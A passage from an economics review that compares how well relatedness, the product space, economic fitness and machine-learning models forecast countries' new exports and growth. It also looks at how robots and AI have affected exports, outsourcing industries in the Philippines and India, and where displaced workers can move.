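| RCA baseline | 3.9% | 263 | 11,413 | 0.592 | 96.7% |
| "Nothing will activate" | none | 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 99.4% |

Accuracy is the share of all forecasts that turn out right. The method in the last row of the table never predicts a new export, which makes it useless, but it is the most accurate because 99.4% of candidates never activate. Any method that does predict new exports loses accuracy by doing so.

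The AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that a method gives a randomly chosen pair that activated a higher score than one that did not, so 0.5 is no better than random guessing. It is misleading here because it measures false alarms against the 409,430 pairs that did not activate. XGBoost raised a false alarm for only 1.6% of them, but that is 6,722 false alarms against 203 correct forecasts, so 97% of the activations it forecast did not occur. The random forest has the highest AUC, but XGBoost gives better advice to individual countries.

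The first column matters most to a government. If each country had received a list of ten products from XGBoost, an average of 0.58 of them would have become specialities within five years, compared with 0.39 from the RCA baseline. That is about 50% more, but only one extra correct suggestion for every five countries, and more than nine in ten suggestions would still have been wrong.

Some forecasts counted as wrong may only have been early. When Albora and colleagues lengthened the wait from one year to ten, the share of correct forecasts among the activations rose. In their example, Bhutan exported no electrical transformers until 2016, but the model had already given the product an unusually high score in 2012. Across the whole test, products with higher scores activated more often, so the scores are informative as a ranking even though the individual forecasts usually fail. A country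 may also never have tried to export a product that was within its reach, and trade records cannot be used to distinguish this from a bad forecast.

In a later test, relatedness added little to the baseline. Fessina, Albora and colleagues (2022), in *Which products activate a product?*, trained random forests on 97 broad sectors and used the results to draw a new map of related products. On average, 4.7% of the map's top ten predictions were correct, against 3.9% for the RCA baseline. The baseline scored slightly higher on F1, which balances false alarms against missed activations, with 0.037 against 0.035. A model using both reached 0.039, so each contained some information that the other lacked.

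### The product space against a random network

Governments rarely use decision trees. Their usual tool, relatedness density calculated from the product space, has predicted less well. Tacchella, Zaccaria and colleagues tested both methods in *Relatedness in the Era of Machine Learning* (2021), using data from 2007 to 2018 and again looking at products with an RCA below 0.25 that might become specialities five years later.

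Countries' exports change so slowly that a model trained on Chile's exports in one year can forecast them in another without learning anything about how products relate. To prevent this, the team removed 13 countries from the data, built each network or model on the remaining 156, and forecast the exports of the 13. They repeated this with other groups until they had forecast every country's exports. Albora and colleagues adopted this design and found that it raised XGBoost's share of correct top-ten forecasts by more than 10%, even though the model learned from less data. They suggest that the model could no longer rely on recognising the country and had to learn the links between products.

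Among the 1,000 pairs that each method scored highest, the RCA baseline was right more than twice as often as the product space. The product space also had no advantage on the top ten forecasts for each country. XGBoost's precision in the top 1,000 was 350% higher than the product space's. Even a network that linked products by the wording of their customs descriptions did better than the RCA baseline on measures that pool all countries.

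The team also replaced the proximities with random numbers. On the pooled measures, this network scored almost as well as the real one. Under the density formula, random proximities make a country's density around any product roughly equal to the share of all products in which it already specialises. A country with specialities in 20% of products scores about 0.2 everywhere, and one with 2% scores about 0.02. A single worldwide ranking therefore puts the missing products of diversified countries first. Diversified countries do add more new products, so the ranking scores well even though it contains no information about which products they will add.

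Pinheiro and colleagues had seen the same weakness and proposed a correction, relative density:

$$\tilde{\omega}_{cp} = \frac{\omega_{cp} - \langle \omega_c \rangle}{\sigma(\omega_c)}$$

The correction subtracts the average density of all the products that country *c* does not yet specialise in and divides by the standard deviation of those densities, so a diversified country no longer gets high scores for everything. Tacchella and colleagues tried a correction of this type and found that it made the forecasts worse in about 45% of cases, because knowing that a country is diversified helps to predict how many products it will add. Comparing products within each country is fairer, and there the random network did much worse than the product space. So the product space does contain information about which products go together, but it predicted new exports no better than looking at the products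 a country already exports a little.

One reason is that the analyst must estimate proximities for about 12.5 million distinct pairs of 5,000 products using data from about 170 countries, so many of the proximities arise by chance. Tacchella and colleagues conclude that relatedness is real but that counting joint specialities is a poor way to measure it, and the success of the trees on the same data supports this conclusion.

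Several of the researchers behind these tests belong to the group that developed economic fitness, a rival to the ECI, so they had some reason to find fault with the product space. But Hidalgo, who co-invented the product space, has published similar results. Stojkoski and Hidalgo (2025), in *Optimizing Economic Complexity*, fitted regressions to products in which countries did not specialise. The countries' RCA five and ten years earlier explained 45.9% of the variation in their later RCA. Relatedness alone explained 14.0%, and adding it to past RCA raised the share explained only to 46.5%. The comparison slightly disadvantages relatedness, which they measured ten years before the outcome, while the most recent RCA was five years old. They describe relatedness as one ingredient of a forecast and object to the common practice of using it alone.

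### Where industries are and where they grow

Trade data cover few countries, so Li and Neffke (2023), in *Evaluating the principle of relatedness*, used the number of employees in 415 industries across 927 US cities for 2011 and 2019. Measuring relatedness requires several small choices, such as whether to count industries that share a city, a firm or a single workplace, and how to correct for chance. Li and Neffke tried 32,480 combinations of these choices. They fitted each one to part of the data, tested it on the rest and repeated this 100 times.

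R² is the share of the variation that a model explains. A model using only the size of each city and each industry explained 66.6% of the variation in local employment, and adding the best measure of relatedness raised this to 77.0%. For growth between 2011 and 2019, the baseline model explained 6.0% and the best measure raised this to 7.6%. The median measure raised the R² of either baseline by only 2% to 3% of its value, and between 10% and 20% of measures did no better than random numbers. The best measure for employment levels did poorly on growth, which suggests that coming out best involves a good deal of luck.

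Growth figures in this database are noisy, which lowers the scores of all the measures. But Li and Neffke also ran a test much closer to a policymaker's task. They looked for industries that were smaller in a city than relatedness would predict, and checked whether these jumped from an RCA below 0.25 in 2011 to above 1 in 2019. Among the industries furthest below their predicted size, 3.36% made the jump, against 2.68% on average, or about 7 more successes per 1,000 recommendations. The measure was better at identifying industries that were unlikely to make the jump, since those already much larger than predicted almost never did.

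Li and Neffke suggest that when an industry fits a city well but is absent, something missing from the data may be holding it back, such as the lack of a port, a bad regulation or a shortage of entrepreneurs. They would therefore use relatedness to find puzzling gaps and then investigate them. Similarly, a country with a density of 0.9 around accounting but no accounting industry may have an obstacle of its own, in which case it would be wrong to blame AI for closing a path that was already blocked.

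The results also depend on whether joint specialities are counted within workplaces, cities or countries. Li and Neffke compared each pair of industries by how similar their workforces were. When this similarity was one standard deviation higher, two industries shared a workplace more than seven times as often, but shared a city only 4% more often and a country 11% more often. The country-level links of the product space are thus a weak indicator of shared workers, the channel through which AI would most obviously weaken a link. Country-level links also forecast growth in American cities no better than a middling combination did. That may be too harsh a test, since Li and Neffke's data are less complete outside the United States and country-level links may work better for forecasting countries.

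Albora and Zaccaria (2022), in *Machine learning to assess relatedness*, used export records of more than 70,000 Italian firms alongside the usual country data. Measures built from countries' exports were unsuitable for forecasting what firms would export next. Measures built from firms' exports were informative about countries as well as firms, although country forecasts still worked best with country data. A national density figure is therefore a poor guide for a company deciding whether to move from call centres into payroll.

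### Electric vehicles as a test of new technology

All these backtests cover periods in which the links between industries changed slowly. Electric vehicles are an exception, since they shifted much of the know-how in a car from mechanical parts to batteries, electronics and software. The Chinese carmaker BYD, which outsold Tesla in late 2024, began as a battery manufacturer.

Ledebur, Bartuska and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of the EV Industry*, studied which countries gained a speciality in any of twelve product codes specific to electric vehicles between 2012 and 2023. They compared three measures, two of which were close to ordinary density. Those two used only a product's direct neighbours in the product space, and one gave extra weight to complex products. The third, closeness centrality, also counts indirect links, so it is high if a country can reach the product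 in a few short steps from its present specialities.

Closeness was the only measure that predicted new specialities. An increase of one standard deviation in closeness raised the odds of a new speciality by 52%, which would take a country with a 5% chance to about 7.4%. Neither direct-neighbour measure had a statistically significant association with entry, but with only twelve products, a modest effect could have gone undetected. Across the whole range of products, however, both had shown larger effects than closeness.

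The team ran this regression on past data rather than fixing a forecast in advance. It also built the product space only once, from 2022 exports, so a country that began to specialise in batteries in 2018 helped shape the product space used to explain its entry. A forecaster in 2012 would have had only a product space based on older exports, including older types of car. The result suggests that entry into a new technology followed some existing strengths, though perhaps not ones that anyone could have identified ten years earlier.

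The team's forecasts for the coming decade depend heavily on the data used. They measured countries' closeness to electric-vehicle products twice, once from trade records and once from a database of more than 60,000 firms in the car industry. Switzerland, Hungary, Sweden, Slovakia and Portugal have the best prospects according to the trade records, but South Korea, China and the United States do according to the firm records. Ledebur and colleagues add that subsidies and local-content rules helped drive China's rise, and product networks don't include these policies.

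### Losing a speciality

AI's largest effects could come through the industries that countries lose, but backtests offer the least evidence on those losses. Neffke, Henning and Boschma reported in 2011 that industries poorly related to the rest of a Swedish region's manufacturing were more likely to disappear from it. Like the finding that closely related industries were more likely to enter, this result describes the odds for a whole group and doesn't identify which industry will go.

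Stojkoski and Hidalgo also ran their regressions on existing specialities. Past RCA explained 75.4% of the variation in later RCA, relatedness 8.7%, and the two together 75.7%. When they measured relatedness twenty years before the outcome and the latest RCA ten years before it, adding relatedness increased the explained variation by about a tenth of a percentage point. Past RCA therefore provides nearly all of this method's predictive power for industries that a country already has.

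Any forecast of losses from AI also has to beat the ordinary rate of loss. If a speciality has a 0.64 probability of surviving five years, about 36% disappear in that time even without AI. Suppose an analyst in 2026 names ten specialities that AI will destroy in a country, and four are gone by 2031. That is only slightly better than chance, because ten picked at random would include 3.6 losses on average.

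Small effects would be hard to detect. Even if AI raised the five-year rate of loss from 36% to 46%, a severe shock, an analyst would need to follow about 185 exposed specialities to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. That assumes specialities are lost independently of one another. In a worldwide recession or a currency crisis, they would be lost together, and the analyst would need to follow more.

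The 36% is also a crude benchmark. It comes from goods exports between 1996 and 2001, so it may not suit call centres or accounting, and it includes many products that only just crossed the RCA threshold. A product with an RCA of 1.05 is far more likely to drop out than one with an RCA of 5, so a fair baseline would compare each exposed speciality with unexposed ones of similar strength. It would also help to count only large, lasting falls, for example from an RCA above 1 to one that stays below 0.25, as the definition of activation does for entries. None of the backtests of activation scored exits this way.

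### Forecasts of economic growth

Complexity methods have a better reputation for forecasting growth than for forecasting particular products. The regressions that link the ECI to later growth fit past data moderately well. The best one in *The Impact of Services on Economic Complexity* had an R² of 0.33, and the paper cautions against using such regressions for prediction.

Growth regressions are also poor at telling one index from another. *729 new measures of economic complexity* (2017) tested 729 variations on the ECI formula. Of these, 32 significantly predicted ten-year growth in at least 9 of 15 regressions, while random numbers never did. So complexity measures do capture something about growth, but when 32 formulas pass the same test, passing is little reason to prefer any one of them. The paper calls attempts to improve on the original index futile.

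A few weeks earlier, *Improving the Economic Complexity Index* (Hidalgo 2017) had reached the opposite conclusion. It reported that a new index, ECI+, predicted growth better than both the ECI and economic fitness in data from 1973 to 2013. Pietronero, Cristelli and colleagues (2017) replied in *Economic Complexity* that ECI+ was mathematically the same as fitness, which they had published in 2012. If so, the same formula performed better under one name than under the other, which casts more doubt on the testing procedure than on either index.

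Fitness differs from the ECI in two ways. It adds up the complexity of a country's products where the ECI averages it, and it lets a product's weakest exporters determine how complex the product is:

$$F_c = \sum_p M_{cp}\,Q_p \qquad\quad Q_p = \frac{1}{\sum_c M_{cp}\,/\,F_c}$$

$F_c$ is the fitness of country *c*, $Q_p$ is the complexity of product *p*, and $M_{cp}$ marks specialities as in the ECI. The calculation repeats the two steps many times. If the only exporter of a product has a fitness of 10, the product's complexity is 10. If a country with a fitness of 0.1 also exports it, the complexity falls to about 0.1. Rich countries such as Norway and the United States export crude oil, which raises its complexity under the ECI, but countries that export little else also export it, which lowers its complexity under the fitness method. Pietronero and colleagues calculated that, for 2015,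 the ECI ranked Qatar 31st and China 42nd, while fitness ranked China first and Qatar 118th.

The fitness group forecasts growth by placing every country on a chart of fitness against income per person and dividing the chart into boxes. To forecast a country's next five years, they move it by the average shift of countries that were in the same box in the past, rather than using a regression. This resembles an old method of weather forecasting that searches the records for days like today. Countries moved in similar directions in some parts of the chart, mostly where fitness is high, so the forecasters can be fairly confident there. Their movements varied much more in other parts, mostly where fitness is low, and these contain many of the countries that most worry about losing their routes into new industries.

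The best-known claim for this method is that it beat the International Monetary Fund's five-year forecasts of income per person by more than 25%. *Computational Socioeconomics* (2019), a review, repeats the claim and adds that the forecast was a weighted average of the result from the chart and an assumption that growth would continue at its rate of the past five years. Part of the gain may therefore come from the growth assumption. The review also reports that the method's errors are not correlated with the Fund's, which would make the two forecasts worth combining. Averaging two forecasts whose errors are uncorrelated and equal in size reduces the typical error by about 29%.

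The fitness group has sometimes been more modest about its forecasts. Its 2019 note, *Economic Complexity*, calls them "competitive and slightly better" than the Fund's.

*Forecasting countries' gross domestic product from patent data* (Ye, Xu and colleagues, 2022) compared the methods on 223 forecasts of annual growth, covering three overlapping periods from 2008–2013 to 2010–2015. The average error was 3.22 percentage points for the Fund and 2.17 for fitness, about a third lower. When fitness was replaced with an index of how widely other countries cite a country's patents, the error was 2.04. These results support the claim. Ye, Xu and colleagues ran the comparison themselves, but they thanked three members of the fitness group for data and discussion, so the check is only partly independent.

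The patent index, which contains no export data, did equally well, so the gain may come less from what countries export than from averaging what similar countries did before. The test has no naive baseline, such as assuming that every country grows at the recent world average, so it cannot show how much either index contributes. The three periods are also unusual because they all began during or just after the financial crisis. The largest improvements over the Fund's forecasts were in Belarus, Egypt, Tunisia, Ukraine and Russia. Egypt and Tunisia had revolutions in 2011, and Ukraine has been at war since 2014. Neither exports nor patents could have revealed these events in advance. The Fund had probably expected faster growth in such places, so any method that happened to forecast slower growth would have looked good.

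The method of looking up similar cases is particularly weak for forecasting the effects of AI, because it needs past countries that went through something comparable. No country in data ending in 2015 had software that could do the work of its call centres. The value of an industry can also change without such software. Stojkoski and Hidalgo give the example of assembled cars, which fell from 17th to 208th among 817 products in complexity between 1962 and 2016 because countries such as Thailand, Morocco and Turkey had learned to export them. A poor country that chose cars in the 1980s for their high complexity would have overestimated how much the industry would improve its ranking.

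## What automation and AI have done to exports so far

The backtests mostly predate language models, but they cover the years when industrial robots spread and took over welding, assembly and packing that firms in rich countries might otherwise have sent to low-wage workers abroad. Robots are therefore the closest precedent with many years of trade data. The data on language models cover only a few years and are mostly industry estimates from India and the Philippines.

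### Robots and imports from poorer countries

Automation in a rich country can push its imports up or down. A German car maker that installs robots may stop buying a part from Tunisia because it can now make the part more cheaply at home. It may also sell more cars and need more of the parts that robots can't yet make. Bastos, Artuc and Rijkers (2020), in *Robots, Tasks, and Trade*, modelled both effects and measured which was larger over two decades.

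The economists compared industries that installed many robots with industries that installed few. But firms may buy robots because foreign competitors are beating them, in which case trade would be driving robot use rather than the reverse. So the economists predicted each industry's robot use from a country's initial labour costs, the share of the industry's workers whose tasks a robot could do, and the world's stock of robots, which stood in for how cheap robots had become. They then examined how trade varied with the predicted use.

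In rich countries, 10% more robots per worker in an industry went with 6.1% more imports from poorer countries in that industry and 11.8% more exports to them. The paper describes this as a 5.7% fall in net imports, but 5.7 is the difference between the two growth rates. If a rich country had imported $100 million and exported $50 million, its imports would rise to $106.1 million and its exports to $55.9 million, so its net imports would hardly change. Most of the poorer countries' extra sales were parts and components. The journal version, *Robots, tasks, and trade* (Artuc, Bastos and Rijkers, 2023), reports the same pattern.

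Mexico did worse. Faber (2020), in *Robots and Reshoring*, studied local labour markets there between 1990 and 2015 and estimated how many American robots competed with the workers in each:

$$E_c = \sum_i \ell_{ci}\,\frac{\Delta R_i\,O_i}{L_i}$$

In this formula, $\ell_{ci}$ is the share of area *c*'s workers who made exports in industry *i* in 1990, $\Delta R_i$ is the increase in American robots in the industry, $O_i$ is how much the industry relied on imports from Mexico, and $L_i$ is the number of Mexicans making its exports. Suppose American car makers add 10,000 robots, imports from Mexico equal 5% of their output, and 100,000 Mexicans make car parts for export. Under the formula, 500 of the robots compete with those 100,000 people, or 5 per thousand. An area with a tenth of its workers in the industry has an exposure of 0.5 robots per thousand workers. National exposure to AI is a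 similar sum weighted by employment, but it uses ratings of what software could do, while Faber used robots that firms had installed.

The employment rate grew by 0.43 percentage points less over the 25 years in areas with average exposure than in areas with none. Faber estimates a national loss of about 270,000 jobs, with the largest effect on machine operators with little schooling. Exports and the number of exporting plants fell by similar proportions. The national total is less certain than the local comparison, because comparing areas misses any effect robots had on all of Mexico at once, such as cheaper imports.

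Faber notes that the results could reflect production returning to the United States or production that never moved to Mexico. The study could not separate the two, and the second is much closer to a lost diversification path. Its design also can't detect whether robots kept an area from entering a new industry later, because it assigns no robot exposure in an industry to areas that had no export workers in that industry in 1990.

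Artuc, Christiaensen and Winkler (2019), in *Does Automation in Rich Countries Hurt Developing Ones*, used records of exports by Mexican municipality from 2004 to 2014. One more American robot per thousand workers cut the growth of exports per worker to the United States by 6.7%. The actual increase was about half a robot per thousand workers, which implies a reduction of a little over 3%. They found no effect on overall wage employment, so the damage to exports is clearer than the damage to jobs even across studies of Mexico alone. In Europe, Riccio, Staccioli and Virgillito (2025), in *European regional employment and exposure to labour-saving technical change*, matched the text of patents to job descriptions and found that more exposed regions had lower employment and wages, especially where the region served as an outsourcing hub. They did not study exports.

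### Who offshored first

A Spanish study helps explain why results for Mexico differ from those for poorer countries in general. Stapleton and Webb (2021), in *Automation, trade and multinational activity*, followed 5,840 manufacturing firms between 1990 and 2016. They used the text of robotics patents to identify when particular tasks could first be automated, a date that Spanish firms could hardly have influenced. Over the whole sample, firms that adopted robots went on to import more from lower-income countries and open more subsidiaries there.

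Firms that had not yet moved work abroad drove that result. Finding suppliers and setting up a plant abroad has a large upfront cost, and robots made these firms productive enough to afford it. Firms that already bought heavily from lower-income countries kept importing the same amount after adopting robots, but a smaller share of their imports came from those countries.

American manufacturers had been sending parts to Mexico for assembly since the 1960s, so many were already offshoring when they adopted robots. Stapleton and Webb suggest this as one reason why studies of Mexico find losses. It also fits Faber's report that an earlier version of the trade paper by Artuc, Bastos and Rijkers did not find the rise in imports from developing countries for the United States.

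If the same logic holds for AI, the countries that already do a rich country's routine office work are the most exposed, and newcomers might gain from firms that have never offshored before. The newcomers' gain is less certain for two reasons. The Spanish survey combines Latin America with all countries outside the EU and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, so the new suppliers could mostly have been Chinese. The gain also depends on firms still needing work from abroad that machines can't do. A robot that welds a car body leaves the wiring to people, but software that handles a whole customer enquiry leaves them much less to do.

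None of these studies used a product network, and nobody has tested whether relatedness predicts or explains the export losses in Mexico. To learn how such losses affect diversification paths, an analyst could check whether areas that lost exports to American robots were later slower to enter the industries closest to the ones they lost.

### Robots and more complex exports

*Economic Complexity and Robot Adoption* (Barros, Delalibera and Ribeiro, 2025) compares countries' own robots per 10,000 workers with their ECI, using data on 61 countries from 1996 to 2022. Ten more robots per 10,000 workers went with an ECI about 0.03 higher in the same year. About three quarters of a country's ECI carries over to the next year, so a lasting increase of ten robots per 10,000 workers would eventually go with an ECI roughly 0.1 higher. That is a small difference on a scale that runs from about −3.5 to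 1.7.

Countries with more low-skilled workers gained more. In the model that allows for this, the effect of one more robot per 10,000 workers is

$$-0.004 + 0.012 \times s$$

where $s$ is the share of low-skilled workers. The effect is close to zero when a third of workers are low-skilled and about 0.007 when 94% are, the highest share in the sample. Barros and colleagues suggest that robots take over repetitive tasks and free people for other work. They also say that their results do not establish causality, since countries that already make sophisticated goods may simply be better at using robots. Because the study used the ECI, it didn't test whether relatedness could predict which products would come next.

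*Robots and Export Quality* (2021) found that robots raised the quality of products countries already export, mainly in developing countries and mainly for goods that started out at low quality. Higher quality doesn't move a country into a new industry, but it may make its products harder for competitors to displace.

*Export Diversification from an Activity Perspective*, a World Bank working paper by Kruse, Timmer and colleagues (2023), is the closest thing to a test of relatedness in this area. They broke the exports of 52 countries into 455 activities, each a type of job in a particular industry, such as machine operators in textiles, and measured specialisation by the pay of the workers behind each country's exports. Ordinary trade data would record Türkiye, Italy and Pakistan all as textile exporters, but in 2018 machine operators in the textile industry accounted for 68% of the value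 of Türkiye's textile exports and only 30% of Italy's, while farm workers accounted for 45% of Pakistan's.

Countries more often gained a speciality in activities close to what they already did. For routine manual work in developing countries, an activity one standard deviation closer was 10.9 percentage points more likely to become a new speciality, compared with 2.9 points in advanced economies. The main regressions used relatedness to explain past specialisation and did not forecast results for held-out countries or years.

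So relatedness worked best for the kind of work that is easiest to automate. Kruse and colleagues also found that poorer countries mostly diversify by moving the same type of work into another industry, for example from operating sewing machines to assembling electronics. Automation that removes a type of job from many industries would block several of these moves at once. Language models may well do this to clerical work, because clerks do similar tasks in call centres, payroll offices and insurance companies.

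### Call centres and software services since 2022

Predictions of trouble for services exporters came soon after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. *How Generative AI Is Changing the Global South's IT Services Sector*, a 2024 report from the Washington think tank ITIF, forecast that AI was likely to disrupt the growth of IT services as a share of poorer countries' jobs and exports. These countries have low exposure overall because few of their people work in IT, but the services they export tend to be easy to automate. The summary of the forecast gives no date or size for the disruption, so the forecast is hard to check.

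Exports have kept growing, but more slowly. *The Philippine Paradox* (Ammachchi, 2026) reports this slowdown for the Philippines. The Philippine outsourcing industry employed about 1.9 million people and earned $40 billion in 2025, according to its trade association, IBPAP, cited by the economist J.C. Punongbayan in his Straits Times column *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). The figures for India come from the technology industry's trade body, Nasscom, as reported by Business Standard, and cover financial years ending in March.

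| Industry and year | Growth in revenue | Growth in jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Philippines, 2023 | 9.2% | 8.2% |
| Philippines, 2025 | 5% | 4.4% |
| Philippines, 2026 (forecast) | 5.3% | 3.6% |
| India, year to March 2025 | 5.9% | about 2.3% |
| India, year to March 2026 (estimate) | 6.1% | 2.3% |

Ammachchi writes that the gap between revenue growth and job growth widened in 2025, but on these figures it was 0.6 points, smaller than the 1.0 points in 2023, and would widen only in 2026, to 1.7 points. The Straits Times reports that Philippine jobs grew 3.7% in 2025. The contact-centre segment alone grew at the same rate, adding about 60,000 workers to reach 1.68 million, so the two accounts may use different measures.

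In July 2026, IBPAP cut its target for 2028 from 2.5 million jobs to between 1.85 and 2.14 million. The lower end would mean fewer jobs than in 2025. IBPAP's original plan, from 2022, was for $59 billion in revenue. Quiambao (2026), in *PH outsourcing sector targets higher-value services amid AI shift*, reports a new range of $43.3 billion to $50.5 billion. The old plan works out at $23,600 of revenue per worker, and the new one at about $23,400 to $23,600. IBPAP now expects a smaller industry with almost the same revenue per worker as it expected before ChatGPT, which suggests that automation is not the reason for the cut.

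AI could still be behind this. If foreign clients handle enquiries with their own software and never hire a Philippine firm, revenue and jobs fall together, and revenue per job stays the same. It would rise only if Philippine firms automated and kept the business. The cut to the target has other possible explanations. Reaching the original target from 2025 would have taken growth of 9.6% a year, which the industry had not managed even in 2023. American politicians are also trying to keep call centres in the United States, and Punongbayan thinks clients may be holding off on expansion before any rule takes effect.

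Layoffs may also take time to show up. Philippine employers can place workers on "floating status", unpaid but still employed, for up to six months. Former employees of TTEC, an American outsourcing firm, allege that it did this to at least 1,500 people. They blame the loss of a contract with the telephone company Verizon rather than AI. Meanwhile, Concentrix expects to create 4,000 jobs at a new site in Quezon City, and Omega Healthcare plans to double its Philippine staff to 5,000 by the end of 2026.

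India's exports of technology and related services reached an estimated $246 billion in the year to March 2026, up 5.6% from $233 billion. Nasscom's *India's tech industry continues to redefine AI-led transformation, efficiency and skilling* (2026) describes the industry as a net hirer, with 135,000 people added, up from 133,000 the year before. Nasscom's president said that hiring of new graduates had fallen and that revenue was growing faster than headcount.

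There are reasons to treat the Indian total with some caution. In the same review, Nasscom raised its estimate of the previous year's revenue from $283 billion to $297 billion, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India's Tech Sector To Expand 6% To $315 Billion in Fiscal 2026*. That $14 billion revision is nearly as large as the $18 billion of growth it reported for the latest year. Nasscom's total also includes the in-house centres that multinationals run in India, which it counts among the industry's main sources of growth. For a sample of Indian IT companies, the rating agency ICRA projected dollar revenue growth of 2–3% for the same year, down from 3.6% the year before, and cited uncertainty over generative AI as one reason. Investors were more worried, and a sell-off in February 2026 wiped about $44 billion off the value of Indian IT shares.

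Job adverts can show a change in hiring before it affects the number of people employed. Alexander Copestake and co-authors studied adverts posted on a large Indian jobs website before ChatGPT. Demand for AI skills rose quickly from about 2016, especially in IT, finance and professional services, and establishments that sought more of these skills later posted fewer vacancies for other jobs. The AI involved was mostly machine learning that predicts or classifies, and the study measured hiring, not exports. Its results suggest that AI can reduce hiring while an industry is still growing.

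Exports did not shrink in either country up to the latest full-year figures, so the 2024 forecast was wrong if it meant that they would. If it meant that they would grow more slowly because of AI, it may be right, but checking this would require an estimate of growth without AI. Assuming that past trends would continue was also only partly right, because both countries kept their industries but Philippine revenue growth fell by almost half between 2023 and 2025.

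These totals are even less informative about diversification paths. India and the Philippines already have large outsourcing industries, so their figures can't show whether AI has stopped a country like Kenya from building one. Within the Philippines, diversification would mean firms moving from answering calls into work such as financial analysis and healthcare administration, but contact centres and related business processing still employ nearly nine in ten of the industry's workers. Punongbayan argues that if software takes over the simple tasks on which recruits used to learn, firms will need paid apprenticeships, because the industry could otherwise end up needing experienced staff without training any. None of these forecasts took relatedness into account.

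### Which programming languages countries take up

Services data are poor, but software can be measured another way because programmers leave detailed records of their work. *The Software Complexity of Nations* (Juhász, Wachs and colleagues, 2024) uses data from GitHub, the main website for sharing code, on how many developers in 163 countries used each of 150 programming languages from 2020 to 2023. Developers rarely use one language alone, so the paper groups the languages into 59 bundles of those often used in the same project, such as the three that make up most web pages.

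They then applied the product-space method to developers instead of exports. On a scale from −1 to 1, Russia scored 0.872 for the complexity of its software but only 0.112 for the complexity of its exported goods, so data on code show abilities that don't appear in customs records.

A country counted as entering a bundle if it specialised in it in both 2022 and 2023 after not doing so in 2020 or 2021. This happened in 42 of 764 possible cases, or about 5.5%. Relatedness density in 2020 was higher in the cases where entry occurred. In the model that controls for fixed differences between countries and between bundles, a density one standard deviation above the average raised the chance of entry by 7.2 percentage points, to between 12% and 13%. Without those controls, the effect was about 2.6 points, and relatedness explained only about 1% of the variation in entry.

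Countries were also less likely to lose a speciality that was closely related to their others. Most backtests of trade ignore such exits. The effect was again modest, with relatedness alone accounting for about 2% of the variation. Some exits had causes that a relatedness network can't capture. Russia, for example, lost several specialities, probably because many of its programmers left after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

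The team measured relatedness before the entries and exits, as a forecast requires. But they estimated the size of the effect on the same cases they used to judge it, and they formed the bundles from projects active in 2024, after the period was over. The main regressions also leave out each country's earlier RCA in the bundle, the simple baseline that outperformed the product space for traded goods. Relatedness therefore explained these changes after the fact, but it is still unclear whether it would have predicted them better than the baseline.

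Juhász and colleagues do not estimate the effect of language models, and they leave to future research whether AI speeds up or slows down a region's move into more sophisticated software. Their data would be a poor place to look for an effect, because they end about a year after ChatGPT came out. Repeating the exercise on newer data would raise another problem. The method counts a developer who uploads code in a programming language as evidence that the country has people who know it. But a coding assistant lets people produce working code in languages they could not write unaided, so a new "speciality" may reflect access to the assistant rather than know-how that could lead to other industries. If that happened everywhere, countries would look more alike and the links between bundles would weaken.

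### Exporting the hardware for AI

AI also creates demand for goods, which may give some countries new industries. An early attempt to connect AI with the product space, in 2021, linked private investment in AI in more than 80 countries to their specialities in goods and services. It offered governments a framework for choosing specialities more than a testable forecast.

*Mapping AI Economic Complexity*, from September 2026, uses a World Trade Organization list of 103 goods that help to build or run AI systems, including memory chips and instruments for inspecting semiconductors. These goods made up 11.3% of world exports in 2007 and 12.4% in 2023, when they were worth $2.82 trillion. Five countries sold 55% of them, and most of the goods fall in the most complex quarter of all products. Japan has the most complex set of specialities, although China has 66 to Japan's 64.

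The paper measures each country's potential by looking only at the goods on the list in which it does not yet specialise:

$$G_c = \frac{1}{n_c}\sum_p \omega_{cp}\,q_p$$

where $n_c$ is the number of those goods, $\omega_{cp}$ is the country's relatedness density around good *p*, and $q_p$ is the good's complexity on a scale from 0 to 1. A country with two goods left, one with a density of 0.3 and a complexity of 0.8 and the other with 0.1 and 0.6, has a potential of (0.24 + 0.06) ÷ 2 = 0.15.

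The paper then compared the average potential of 141 countries in 2007–2011 with changes in three outcomes by 2019–2023, controlling for income, overall complexity and the starting level of each outcome. AI-enabling goods grew more as a share of exports in countries with more potential. The coefficient is 0.16 (p = 0.011), so a country whose potential was 0.1 higher gained about 1.6 percentage points more export share, though the data are consistent with anything from about 0.4 to 2.8 points. Testing three outcomes makes a chance result more likely, but this one would still pass the usual 5% test after a correction for that.

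The link with new specialities is weaker. Countries with a potential 0.1 higher had about 1.6 more new specialities, but the plausible range runs from roughly half a speciality fewer to almost four more (p = 0.13). The third outcome, the standing of a country's specialities relative to other countries, had a p-value of 0.29. With only 141 countries, the regression could have missed a real effect of relatedness on entry into new goods.

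Potential describes only goods in which a country did not specialise, so it is odd that it is associated with a larger export share but not clearly with more specialities. Exports may have grown in goods the country already sold, or in new ones that did not reach an RCA of 1. A worldwide boom in chips could also explain this, since it would raise every exporter's share and leave RCA about the same.

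The regression used every country and year to estimate the coefficient, leaving no data to test it, and did not compare relatedness with the RCA baseline. The paper says its scores are not a validated forecast of diversification. So far, relatedness has only explained part of the change in this trade after it happened.

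## Occupation networks and where displaced workers can go

When an industry shrinks, a country keeps some of the industry's know-how if the workers find related jobs. Former call-centre staff who move into payroll or insurance claims take their skills with them, and those industries may grow as a result. If they drive taxis instead, the country loses the know-how even though nobody stays unemployed. Export records don't show which of these happened. An occupation network, which links jobs the way the product space links products, at least indicates which moves are likely.

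### Job moves, shared skills and co-location

The most direct way to link two occupations is to count how many people move from one to the other. Del Rio-Chanona, Mealy and colleagues (2021), in *Occupational mobility and automation*, did this for 464 occupations, using US survey records from 2010 to 2017. An occupation *i* has a link to itself and links to other occupations *j*, with the strengths

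$$A_{ii} = r \qquad\text{and}\qquad A_{ij} = (1-r)\,P_{ij}$$

Here $r$ is the probability that someone who changes jobs stays in the same occupation, and $P_{ij}$ is the probability that someone who leaves occupation *i* goes to occupation *j*. If half of all job changers keep their occupation and a fifth of those who leave call-centre work become bookkeepers, the link from call-centre work to bookkeeping is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. The link from bookkeeping to call-centre work may be much weaker, whereas proximity in the product space is the same in both directions.

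Recorded job moves reflect everything that helps or hinders a move, including pay, licences, employers' prejudices and the job market at the time. A strong link to warehouse work may mean only that warehouses were hiring then, and two jobs that suit the same people may have no link because nobody had a reason to switch.

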